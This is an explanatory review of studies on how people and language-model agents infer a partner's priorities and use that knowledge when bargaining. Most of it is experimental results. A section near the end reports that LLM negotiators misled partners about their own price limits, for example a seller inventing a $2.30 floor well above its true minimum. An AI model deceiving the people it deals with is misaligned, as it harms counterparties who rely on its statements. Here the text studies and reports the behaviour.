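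These tests also gave BEDA advantages that an agent in an open conversation wouldn't have. The researchers supplied the list of facts, trained the estimators separately for each task, and left out results in which a model failed to follow the required format. Even then, some agents ignored the facts selected for them. In one failed dialogue, the keeper just repeated a false claim about where a painting was. The estimator also made an error, predicting that the burglar didn't know he had already opened the right container and seen the painting there.

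### Mistaking one's own priorities for the partner's

People who know little about someone else often assume that person is like them, which psychologists call egocentric projection. *Mind or Message?* tests whether language models do this too. Its 160 negotiations concern job offers and supplier contracts, with five issues and five options for each. Each side has a private table showing how many points each issue is worth. The two sides want the same option on one issue, and their top priorities always differ.

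After the negotiations ended, the researchers gave one language model 2,880 sets of questions about the fixed transcripts, nine for each side of each negotiation. In the basic version, the model took the role of one negotiator, saw that negotiator's points, and had to describe the other side's priorities and limits.

It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the issue both sides agreed on only 36.9% of the time, and misjudged the partner's reservation value by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its confidence did not help identify mistakes, averaging 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

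For the projection test, the researchers told the model that it was an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind, then varied only its table of points. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its points matched the partner's, but only 51.6% of the time when they were opposed to the partner's. The partner's words and offers were identical in both cases, so the 15-percentage-point difference must have come from the model's own interests.

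The direction of the difference makes projection the likely explanation, because a reader that assumes the partner shares its priorities will be right more often when the partner does share them. The researchers used an outsider because changing a negotiator's own points would have made its earlier offers look inconsistent, and that inconsistency, rather than projection, could have affected the answers.

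Other changes had smaller effects. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone, while keeping the offers the same, changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change how often the model found the top priority, although the model guessed a slightly higher reservation value for senior partners.

Projection can be reasonable: someone who knows nothing about a stranger's taste in food can reasonably start from their own. It was misleading here because the two sides never had the same top priority. The test also doesn't show whether the model assumed that the partner was similar or was just biased toward the numbers in its prompt. Either way, a test in which both sides have similar preferences will overstate how well a model understands its partner.

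The audit also asked the model what its partner believed about the model's own priorities. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. *Mind or Message?* takes this as evidence that agents track the conversation better than they track the partner's mental state. But the same model answered for both sides, so some of the agreement may come from it interpreting the transcript the same way both times.

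The audit can't show what the negotiators themselves understood, because the model read a finished transcript even when it took the role of a negotiator. It scored about as well in that role as in the role of an outsider. The paper doesn't name the two model families the negotiators came from, so it's hard to judge how far the results apply to current models.

Agents reached poor deals however these questions are answered. On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, they chose the best option no more often than if they had picked at random from all the deals acceptable to both. They lost 19.5% of the possible joint value when told to be truthful about their priorities and 21.6% when allowed to misrepresent them, so dishonesty wasn't the main cause.

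### Answering questions and negotiating well

Many tests of theory of mind only ask questions about a story or dialogue produced by others. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is one such test, built from the human dialogues in CaSiNo. After each round, a model must identify how each camper ranks the three goods, how each thinks the other ranks them, and what the campers intend by particular messages, such as building rapport or describing a need. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the models did significantly worse than people.

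The correct answer about a partner's top priority can change during a dialogue. In one example, a camper says they really need food and don't care much about water, so food seems to be their top priority. In the next round, they ask for all the firewood and only one package of food, and the correct answer changes to firewood. Tracking such changes is useful in negotiation.

Chan and colleagues based the test's correct answers on what the campers had expressed so far, not on the private rankings that the game had assigned them. If a camper pretended convincingly to want water most, "water" would be the correct answer. The test therefore measures how well a model understands what people say about their preferences, but not how well it judges whether to believe them, which a negotiator also has to do.

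NegotiationToM doesn't measure how well a model uses questions and offers, because the model can't ask or make any. In a live negotiation, it could ask which good its partner needs most, or make an offer and see how the partner responds. It would also have to consider what its questions and offers revealed about its own priorities.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) provides some evidence on whether negotiations end in better deals when the model answers questions about them more accurately. It splits the negotiations into two halves by the accuracy of the model's answers. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the possible joint value, only slightly less than the 21.3% lost in the less accurate half. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, 26.7% of deals in the more accurate half included the best option, compared with 18.8% in the less accurate half.

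That is a modest link, and it doesn't show that understanding the partner caused the better deals. Some negotiators may have stated their priorities more clearly, which would have made the questions easier and the deals better. An experimenter could test the causal claim by telling some agents part of their partner's priorities before the negotiation.

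## Bargaining with knowledge of the other side's priorities

When two sides bargain over several terms rather than a single price, each can give way on terms it cares little about in return for terms it cares about more. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. Logrolling requires some idea of what the other side cares about, so knowing a partner's priorities ought to help both sides.

### Trading across issues

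Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had students negotiate a job offer. The candidate wanted a high bonus and a long vacation, and the recruiter wanted the opposite. But the two issues mattered to them to different degrees:

| Issue | Most the candidate can get | Most the recruiter can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus | 4,000 points | 1,600 points |
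| Vacation | 1,600 points | 4,000 points |

Suppose that the points for each issue rise evenly from zero. Three possible deals are then worth:

| Deal | Candidate | Recruiter | Joint value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway on both issues | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| Highest bonus, shortest vacation | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Lowest bonus, longest vacation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Meeting halfway on everything looks fair, but the best trade gives each side 1,200 points more.

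A recruiter who knows both sets of points can also use that knowledge selfishly. If the recruiter offers the shortest vacation and 71% of the highest bonus, the candidate gets 2,840 points, slightly more than from meeting halfway, and the recruiter gets 4,464. This deal is Pareto-efficient, but its joint value is 7,304 rather than 8,000 because the recruiter keeps part of a bonus that is worth more to the candidate. If only one agent knows the other side's priorities, it should therefore be able to enlarge the total and take most of the increase.

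The full exercise had eight issues, four of which allowed trades like this one. The sides had directly opposed interests on two others, including salary, and wanted the same thing on the remaining two, such as a job in San Francisco. The highest possible joint value was 13,200 points.

### How often people miss the gains

People often don't look for such trades. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many discover otherwise, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who do so early earn more than those who do so late. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they report the same mistaken assumption in people's numerical estimates, ratings and what they say while thinking aloud. Accurate negotiators might earn more partly because they are better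 negotiators in other ways, so these results don't prove that accuracy raises earnings.

Negotiators can also fail to notice that they want the same thing. Thompson ran a simulation with eight issues, and both sides had identical preferences on two of them. According to *Mythical Fixed Pie*, on at least one of those two issues, 39% of pairs failed to choose the outcome both preferred. Thompson and Hastie found that this error was unrelated to overlooking possible trades.

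Later evidence supports the finding about shared interests. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*. Pairs in those experiments missed an outcome both sides preferred in about one in five agreements, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026). The language models in *Mind or Message?* did much worse, though the tasks differed too much for a close comparison.

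### Thinking about the other side's interests

Galinsky and colleagues tested whether people bargain better when they deliberately consider the other side. They compared perspective taking (working out what someone thinks and wants) with empathy (responding to what someone feels). All the participants were MBA students on negotiation courses.

Two of the experiments concerned the sale of a petrol station. No price alone could work, because the most the buyer could pay was below the seller's minimum. However, the seller was about to go on a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price plus a job, but only if they discovered these needs by talking.

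In the first experiment, 24 of 35 pairs found a deal of this kind. Pairs that scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire succeeded more often, though this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). In the second experiment, Galinsky and colleagues gave 76 buyers different instructions. Of the buyers told to focus on their own role, 39% reached a deal that met both sides' needs, compared with 54% of those told to imagine the seller's feelings and 76% of those told to consider the seller's thoughts and interests. Considering the seller's thoughts and interests clearly worked better than focusing on one's own role, but its advantage over imagining the seller's feelings could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

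The third experiment used the job offer with eight issues and gave the instructions to the recruiters:

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint value | Pairs reaching the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Consider the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

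Perspective taking raised joint value significantly compared with the control instructions. The evidence that it helped the recruiters themselves is weaker. They averaged 705 points more, but individual scores varied so much that a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The difference became significant only when Galinsky and colleagues adjusted for the candidate's score. Because one side gains points largely at the other's expense, the adjusted comparison is close to a second test of joint value.

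Debra Gilin, one of the co-authors, later led research with other tasks, including a game in which players repeatedly chose whether to disarm or attack. Perspective taking and empathy each suited some situations, according to Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*. So the advantage of perspective taking over empathy probably depends on the task.

The students in these experiments received no extra information about their partners. The instructions only directed their attention to the partner's interests, and the students had to find out the rest by asking.

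### A car sale with four information conditions

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) directly gave language models information about the other side's priorities. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each negotiation used new random weights for how much each term mattered to each agent. An agent's score ran from 0 for its worst feasible contract to 1 for its ideal one. Both agents used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025.

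An informed agent saw a list that sorted its partner's preferences into critical, important and flexible. It also received advice on exploiting the list, such as demanding something in return for any item the partner badly needed. In the published prompts, the partner isn't told about the list or the advice, so in theory access to the list shouldn't have hurt the informed agent.

Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition:

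| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint value | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's rise is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's fall is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that being informed helped the seller. Informing only the buyer made no clear difference to either side. When both were informed, joint value rose by about 5%, and the buyer got all of the increase.

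These averages must leave out failed negotiations, because counting failures as zero would make the standard error for buyers facing an informed seller more than twice what Cosentino and colleagues report. Including failures as zeros also changes the result considerably. The buyer's average then hardly changes when the seller is informed (0.566 to 0.561), while the seller's falls from 0.388 to 0.314. However, the failure rate is unreliable. With neither side informed, 13% of negotiations failed in the first set but only 5% in a second set of 100.

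Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model from 2025. Informing only the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's, by 0.016, but this time failures didn't rise. Informing only the buyer lowered the buyer's score by 0.013 and raised the seller's by 0.037. These last two changes are small enough to be noise, but the information still didn't clearly help the agent that had it.

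The lists gave only a rough ranking, not the exact weights. The ranking was probably enough to find good trades, since the job candidate and recruiter need to know only which issue the other cares about more. It was less suited to pressing the partner for concessions, which requires knowing how much of one term the partner would give up for another.

The rules also gave agents little leverage. Walking away was worth only as much as their worst feasible contract, so almost any deal was better than none, and the prompt stressed that making a deal was important. A seller in this position can't credibly threaten to leave. It can still agree to a sedan the buyer wants in exchange for a better price, but the sellers mostly failed to do this.

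### From knowing to conceding

One possible explanation is that the agents ignored the lists. To check, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning each agent wrote before its message and extract what the agent believed its partner wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right, such as a higher or lower price. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. Informed sellers improved more slowly, and even uninformed agents did better than chance.

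In one negotiation, an informed buyer wrote before making any offer that the seller wanted a high price, preferred sedans and liked annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or down payment, so the buyer could push for better terms on those.

This shows that the agents read the lists, but it is weaker evidence that they understood their partners, because an informed agent can score well by copying from its prompt. A model's written reasoning also does not necessarily determine its next offer, so Cosentino and colleagues examined the offers as well.

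They measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent believed its partner wanted, and whether the agent got anything for itself in the same move. The first measure, *c*, is called concession:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*<sub>f</sub> × Δ<sub>f</sub>)

The sum covers every term *f* for which the agent's reasoning mentions a partner preference. Δ<sub>f</sub> is the change in the agent's offer on that term, and *d*<sub>f</sub> is +1 if the agent believes the partner wants more of it and −1 if it believes the partner wants less. Moves against the partner's wishes count as zero.

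The second measure, *g*, is called own gain:

*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θ<sub>k</sub>) × Δ<sub>k</sub>

This averages the changes on the agent's own *K* most important terms. The sign of the weight θ<sub>k</sub> makes a change positive when it favors the agent.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts the price by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The concession is (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. If the seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value, changing only the price gives it a gain of (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.3, its gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, so it has received something in return for the concession.

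Agents rarely managed this, and their own gain from a concession was usually close to zero or negative. With Qwen3, the informed side tended to get the least in return in both one-sided conditions. Qwen3 sellers generally offered what they thought the buyer wanted, so knowing more gave them more ways to please the buyer. Qwen3 buyers generally held back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to accommodate their partner as both buyers and sellers.

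The own-gain measure probably understates the agents' performance somewhat. It counts only gains made in the same turn, so it misses a concession that repays an earlier favour or earns one later. If price is among the agent's top priorities, any concession on price automatically lowers its own gain.

The final contracts are better evidence that buyers and sellers weren't making the trades. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model or interior, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got nearly the same price as sellers who got their way; the average difference was less than $1,000.

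In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone named than to how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. An agent that cares little about price should be willing to concede on it in return for something else, so the weak link between the final price and the two sides' priorities suggests that few such trades took place. To show that the first price caused the final one, an experimenter would have to set the opening price at random.

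### Requiring a trade in every offer

A reminder might help agents that know what their partners want but don't ask for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents complete a trade plan before every offer. The plan named a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

They compared informed and uninformed pairs with and without the plan, again with 100 negotiations each. They also calculated how far each deal fell short of the nearest Pareto-efficient contract:

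| Condition, Qwen3 | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance from efficiency | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither informed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Neither informed, with plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both informed, with plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The plan didn't make deals more efficient. The failure rate among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%, but it varied enough between identical conditions that the rise may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear improvement either.

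Knowledge of each other's priorities, by contrast, did make the completed deals more efficient, reducing the distance from efficiency by more than a third for Qwen3 and by about a third for DeepSeek-R1. The agents used the information to reach somewhat better deals for the pair, but not to get more for the side that had it.

In one negotiation with the plan, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade on its own, but the seller's undid what the buyer had asked for. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can state a trade but can't coordinate a series of them. The example fits that conclusion, but the plan might also have made the agents negotiate worse by forcing them to propose a new exchange when they should have answered the last one.

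### Newer models and training

Prompting a model to think about its partner can make it negotiate worse. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to infer its partner's preferences, choose an action and predict the partner's response. Its average score across four negotiation games, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.454 to 0.353. In a job interview with five issues, it fell from 0.476 to 0.221. A similar instruction had helped the students studied by Galinsky and colleagues, who presumably already knew how to act on what they inferred.

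Training on the same kind of reasoning did help. Hua and colleagues trained the small model on example negotiations produced by GPT-5.2. The small model averaged 0.546 when the examples included reasoning about the partner and 0.500 when they included only the actions.

The untrained model inferred its partner's preferences with 62% accuracy but correctly predicted the partner's next action only about 54% of the time. Training raised accuracy on next actions by roughly 30 percentage points. Trained versions that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little connection with success. However, accuracy about preferences varied only between about 63% and 71%, which makes a connection harder to detect.

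Still, the result suggests that the car sellers may not have known how much each preference was worth to the buyer. A seller can know that the buyer wants a sedan without knowing whether the buyer would pay $1,000 more to get one.

Hua and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its own results. In the job interview, this raised its score from 0.479 to 0.594, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.5 (0.590). The model learned to defend its high-priority terms. When it played the worker, the share of agreements with its preferred workplace rose from 39% to around 70%.

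Newer models don't seem to have improved equally at every kind of bargaining. GPT-5.5 scored far above GPT-4.1 when haggling over Craigslist goods (0.746 against 0.540), but almost the same in the job interview (0.590 against 0.588). The two games use different scales, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. However, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models realised more of the possible joint surplus and avoided harmful contracts more reliably.

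One agent's gain can also come almost entirely at its partner's expense. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers in negotiations over seven to ten terms, rewarding only the seller's own result. With the standard training settings, the 31-billion-parameter model clearly improved, but the buyer's loss equalled 93% of the seller's gain, and joint value barely changed. With three times the learning rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, and joint value rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2.

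Even then, most of the seller's gain came from terms on which the two sides had opposing interests. The trained model proposed specific terms at the start of nearly every negotiation, and these first proposals strongly favoured itself. Such openings may exploit the same anchoring that Cosentino and colleagues saw, but Tabacof and Joglekar couldn't establish that they caused the gain. A smaller model improved even more, though it started with specific terms in only a fifth of negotiations.

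They also had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra play the seller without special training. These scored 0.515 and 0.504, no better than a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that also had no special training (0.525). None of the agents knew its partner's priorities, so it's unclear whether newer or specially trained models would use that knowledge better than Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did. Repeating the car sale with these models under the same four information conditions would answer this.

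Another approach is to give both sides' priorities to someone with no stake in the deal. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice shared interests. This fits the evidence that language models project their own priorities onto a partner.

Yang and Nyarko tried this with people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After a pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in private and proposed a new version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both did in 65 of 75 pairs. The new version kept the price in 73 cases but always added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay or who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements included anything beyond the price.

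People in the pairs that received a proposal rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs that kept their first deal. Some of this difference may come from the attention of a private interview, which the other pairs didn't get. Yang and Nyarko also had no table of points for the added terms, so they couldn't measure how much of the possible joint value the pairs gained.

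## Bargaining with knowledge of the other side's price limit

Experimenters have had trouble showing, in people or in language models, that knowing the other side's limit helps in bargaining over price alone. It should help even though the two sides have no other term to trade, because a seller who knows that a buyer would pay up to $2.55 can ask for $2.50 and refuse to go much lower. In one large set of tests, however, the informed side consistently got the smaller share.

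### What people do when they know each other's stakes

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an experiment they ran in 1979 with players at separate computer terminals. Each pair had to agree how to divide a set of lottery tickets, which determined each player's chance of winning their own cash prize. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance. If the pair didn't agree, neither won anything. As in bargaining over a price, a player could get more only if the other got less.

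Nash's theory predicts an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are, because its solution does not depend on the units used to measure each side's gains. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Eight pairs of players who each knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. In eleven other pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average. That player would have needed 75% for the expected winnings to be equal.

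That average combines two clusters of deals, one around equal tickets and the other around equal expected winnings (Roth 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*). Knowing the prizes gave players a second idea of what was fair, equal expected winnings, which favored the player with the smaller prize. In a follow-up experiment, players learned what the prizes were worth in an artificial currency instead of in money. This information was strategically equivalent but didn't have the same effect. Roth concludes that the effect is partly social and depends on which claims both players find credible.

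Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, wanted to find out whose knowledge mattered. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and everyone knew at least their own. The experiment varied who knew both prizes and whether this was public. In the public version, the instructions told both players who would learn what. In the other version, each player knew only that the partner might or might not have been told. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, gives the percentage of pairs that failed to agree:

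| Who knew both prizes | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Deals that gave the $5 player about 80% of the tickets, and so gave each side expected winnings of about $4, became common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made no such difference. A player with the larger prize gains nothing by pointing out that the prizes differ, so the information was useful only to the $5 player.

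Even the $5 player didn't always profit from knowing both prizes. When the information wasn't public, the $5 player got better terms but more negotiations failed, and the two effects cancelled out. The failure rate was highest when only the $5 player knew both prizes and couldn't tell whether the partner did. If the $20 player doubted the claim "my prize is only $5", the $5 player had no way to know whether the doubt was sincere or a bluff. Making the same information public reduced failures from 33% to 19%, which left more room for a net gain.

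In these games a deal was always worth making. When the surplus is small, information may help people notice that a deal is possible. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) found that more information raised the agreement rate in negotiations over several issues when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, more information could lower the agreement rate, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair.

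### When people can't set aside what they know

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber found that people with more information often can't work out how a less informed person would see things, though economists usually assume they can. Their better-informed participants failed to ignore private information even when ignoring it would have earned them more. Market competition reduced this "curse of knowledge" by about half. In haggling, a seller whose limit is $1.65 might overestimate how easily the buyer can guess that limit, and so ask for too little.

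Sharing information can also push two sides further apart. In legal disputes, each side often has to show the other its evidence before trial, and most theories of this process assume that it helps them settle. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Loewenstein and Moore, 2004) tested this assumption in a bargaining experiment. When the shared information was open to several interpretations, people read it in their own favour, their expectations diverged and they took longer to settle. For example, the seller of a used car might present a large repair bill as proof that the car is now in good condition, while the buyer takes it as a sign of more trouble to come. In the same experiment, sharing information with only one obvious interpretation brought expectations together.

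A price limit is a single number, so it leaves little room for this kind of disagreement. That makes it a fairly clean test of whether an agent can use what it knows about its partner.

### Five language models haggling over groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with language models that bought and sold ten cheap products, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller submitted a price and a message at the same time. Following Chatterjee and Samuelson's trading rule, they made a deal at the average of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's. If they never reached a deal, both got nothing.

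For a kilogram of rice, the computer drew the seller's limit from the range $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. An uninformed agent knew the range of its partner's limit but not the exact figure. Because the seller's limit never exceeded the buyer's, both sides could be sure that a deal was possible, and $2.10 was always acceptable to both. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so the outcomes differed mainly in price.

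Each model played both sides, with 80 negotiations in each information condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus:

| Model | Both know the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
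| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

With every model, the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so the surplus is 90 cents. If only the buyer is uninformed, a buyer played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 0.701 of the surplus, or 63 cents, and pays about $1.92. If only the seller is uninformed, the price is about $2.26. When both know both limits, it is about $2.08. A seller who knew the buyer's limit should have been able to raise the price towards $2.55, but got 16 cents less than when both sides were informed.

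The last column allows a stricter comparison, in which only one agent's knowledge changes. When the seller learned the buyer's limit and the buyer still knew only the seller's range, the seller's share fell by 15 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. When the buyer learned the seller's limit instead, the buyer's share fell by 6 to 21 points.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what game theory predicts, although they note that the prediction comes from somewhat different bargaining games. In this game, neither side could make a take-it-or-leave-it final offer. Two rational agents could both name $2.10 every time, and neither could gain by changing its price alone, whatever it knew. In theory, then, the information could be worthless here. But a sensible agent has no reason to do worse with it than without it, particularly as the published prompts don't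 tell the uninformed agent that its partner knows its limit. The informed agent could have bargained as if it knew only the range, and kept about half of the surplus.

### Why the uninformed side did better

Part of the explanation is that uninformed agents based their first offers on an optimistic guess at their partner's limit, typically about a fifth of the way into the range of possible limits from the end that suited them. For an uninformed rice buyer, this guess was about $1.38. The true limit was usually less favourable, so 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened with a price their partner could never have accepted. When both sides knew both limits, only 5–7% did so.

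Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured every offer as a fraction of the surplus and averaged the results over the five models. Converted to the rice example with limits of $1.65 and $2.55, the offers look like this:

| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer's first and last offers | Seller's first and last offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $1.76, $2.08 | $2.44, $2.06 |
| Only the seller | $1.39, $1.97 | $2.39, $1.94 |
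| Only the buyer | $1.83, $2.27 | $2.96, $2.22 |

An uninformed buyer starts 37 cents lower than an informed one facing an informed seller. It then raises its offer by 58 cents instead of 32, but still finishes 11 cents lower. Knowing the seller's limit seems to have discouraged buyers from making low offers. A buyer who knows that the seller can't go below $1.65 rarely offers $1.39, even though the rules allow it and the low offer would have helped.

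The informed side also made softer offers. When only the seller was informed, its first offer was 5 cents lower than when both were, and its last was 12 cents lower. Both agents made their first offers before seeing anything from the other, so the 5-cent difference must come from the instructions. The informed seller's prompt had an extra sentence stating that the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. The other 7 cents appeared during the negotiation, probably in response to the buyer's very low offers.

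Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents settle easily because they know a mutually beneficial deal exists, but this can't be the whole explanation, since uninformed agents could work that out from the ranges. An agent that knows its partner's exact limit can also calculate how much the partner would gain at each price, which may make an even or generous split seem reasonable. The prompts also gave the agents reasons to be moderate. The published prompt has no instruction to get the best possible price, and the rice seller's description mentions "making a modest profit". A seller that knows the buyer's limit can see that $1.94 already gives it a modest profit.

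They also compare the uninformed side's advantage to Schelling's idea that weakness can act as a commitment. The comparison only partly fits, because the uninformed agents did concede, and conceded more than the informed ones. The curse of knowledge seems a closer match, because the informed models, like the people Camerer and colleagues studied, failed to ignore information that was costing them money.

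Other evidence suggests that an extreme first offer helps the side that makes it. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 play each other in 15,000 negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made large concessions and got 77% of the surplus on average, the highest share of any seller, while closing 96% of possible deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, got only 24% of the surplus and had the lowest deal rate, 86%. The prompts recommended aggressive opening offers to every model, so the models differed in how far they followed that advice.

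### Misleading messages that didn't pay

The informed agents were, on average, misleading about their own price limits, so too much honesty doesn't explain why they lost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 each conversation and both limits, and had it rate how honest the informed agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 means lying outright, 1 misleading without technically lying, 2 keeping quiet about unhelpful facts, and 4 being fully helpful even at the agent's own expense. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when it was the informed side. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest overall.

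In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It complained that the buyer's offer of $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. In another, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told the buyer that its minimum for some bananas was $1.20. It still sold them for $1.55, which gave it slightly less than half of the surplus.

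Miceli-Barone and colleagues also plot each model's honesty against its average gain and find that all five models gained about the same. This can't show whether dishonesty helps a model gain more, because each model played against itself, and whatever it gained as a misleading seller it lost as the buyer. If nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, the average share has to be close to one half. Testing whether lying is profitable would require pairing more honest models with less honest ones.

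GPT-5.2 also rated how readily the uninformed agents believed their partners, from 0 for complete distrust to 4 for complete trust. The averages were between 2.2 and 2.7, just above the midpoint. This result is weaker than the one for honesty. When the researchers repeated the ratings with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, three of the five models scored slightly below the midpoint as uninformed buyers.

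The two judges ranked 16 sets of negotiations almost identically by honesty, but disagreed about what counts as a lie. In a comparison of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave sellers the lowest honesty score in about 3% of its ratings, compared with 13% for GLM 5.2 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One researcher rated 20 negotiations by hand and was stricter than all three models. GPT-5.2 probably underestimates how often these agents lie.

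To measure the effect of conversation, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices. The uninformed side still came out ahead. In the rice example, an uninformed buyer paid about 16 cents less than the even-split price with messages and 9 cents less without them. An uninformed seller's advantage was about 7 cents with messages and 5 cents without, a difference that could easily be chance. Conversation increased the buyer's advantage, so the informed seller would have done better without messages, however misleading its own were.

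The exact amounts are uncertain. In the main experiment, with messages, GPT-5.2's advantage as an uninformed seller was about 11 cents rather than 7.

### Training agents to make money

Models that haven't practised bargaining may use information badly only because they haven't been rewarded for using it well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. In one set of runs, they trained only the buyer, with an untrained copy of the same model as the seller. The buyer always knew the seller's limit, while the seller knew only the buyer's range.

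In that situation, training lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, or 41 cents in the rice example. Results from the message experiment also show how much the buyer gained from its knowledge. The table gives the buyer's share in completed deals with a seller who never knew the buyer's limit:

| Buyer | Knows the seller's limit | Knows only the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 31% | 34% |
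| Trained with GRPO | 65% | 48% |
| Trained with CISPO | 72% | 43% |

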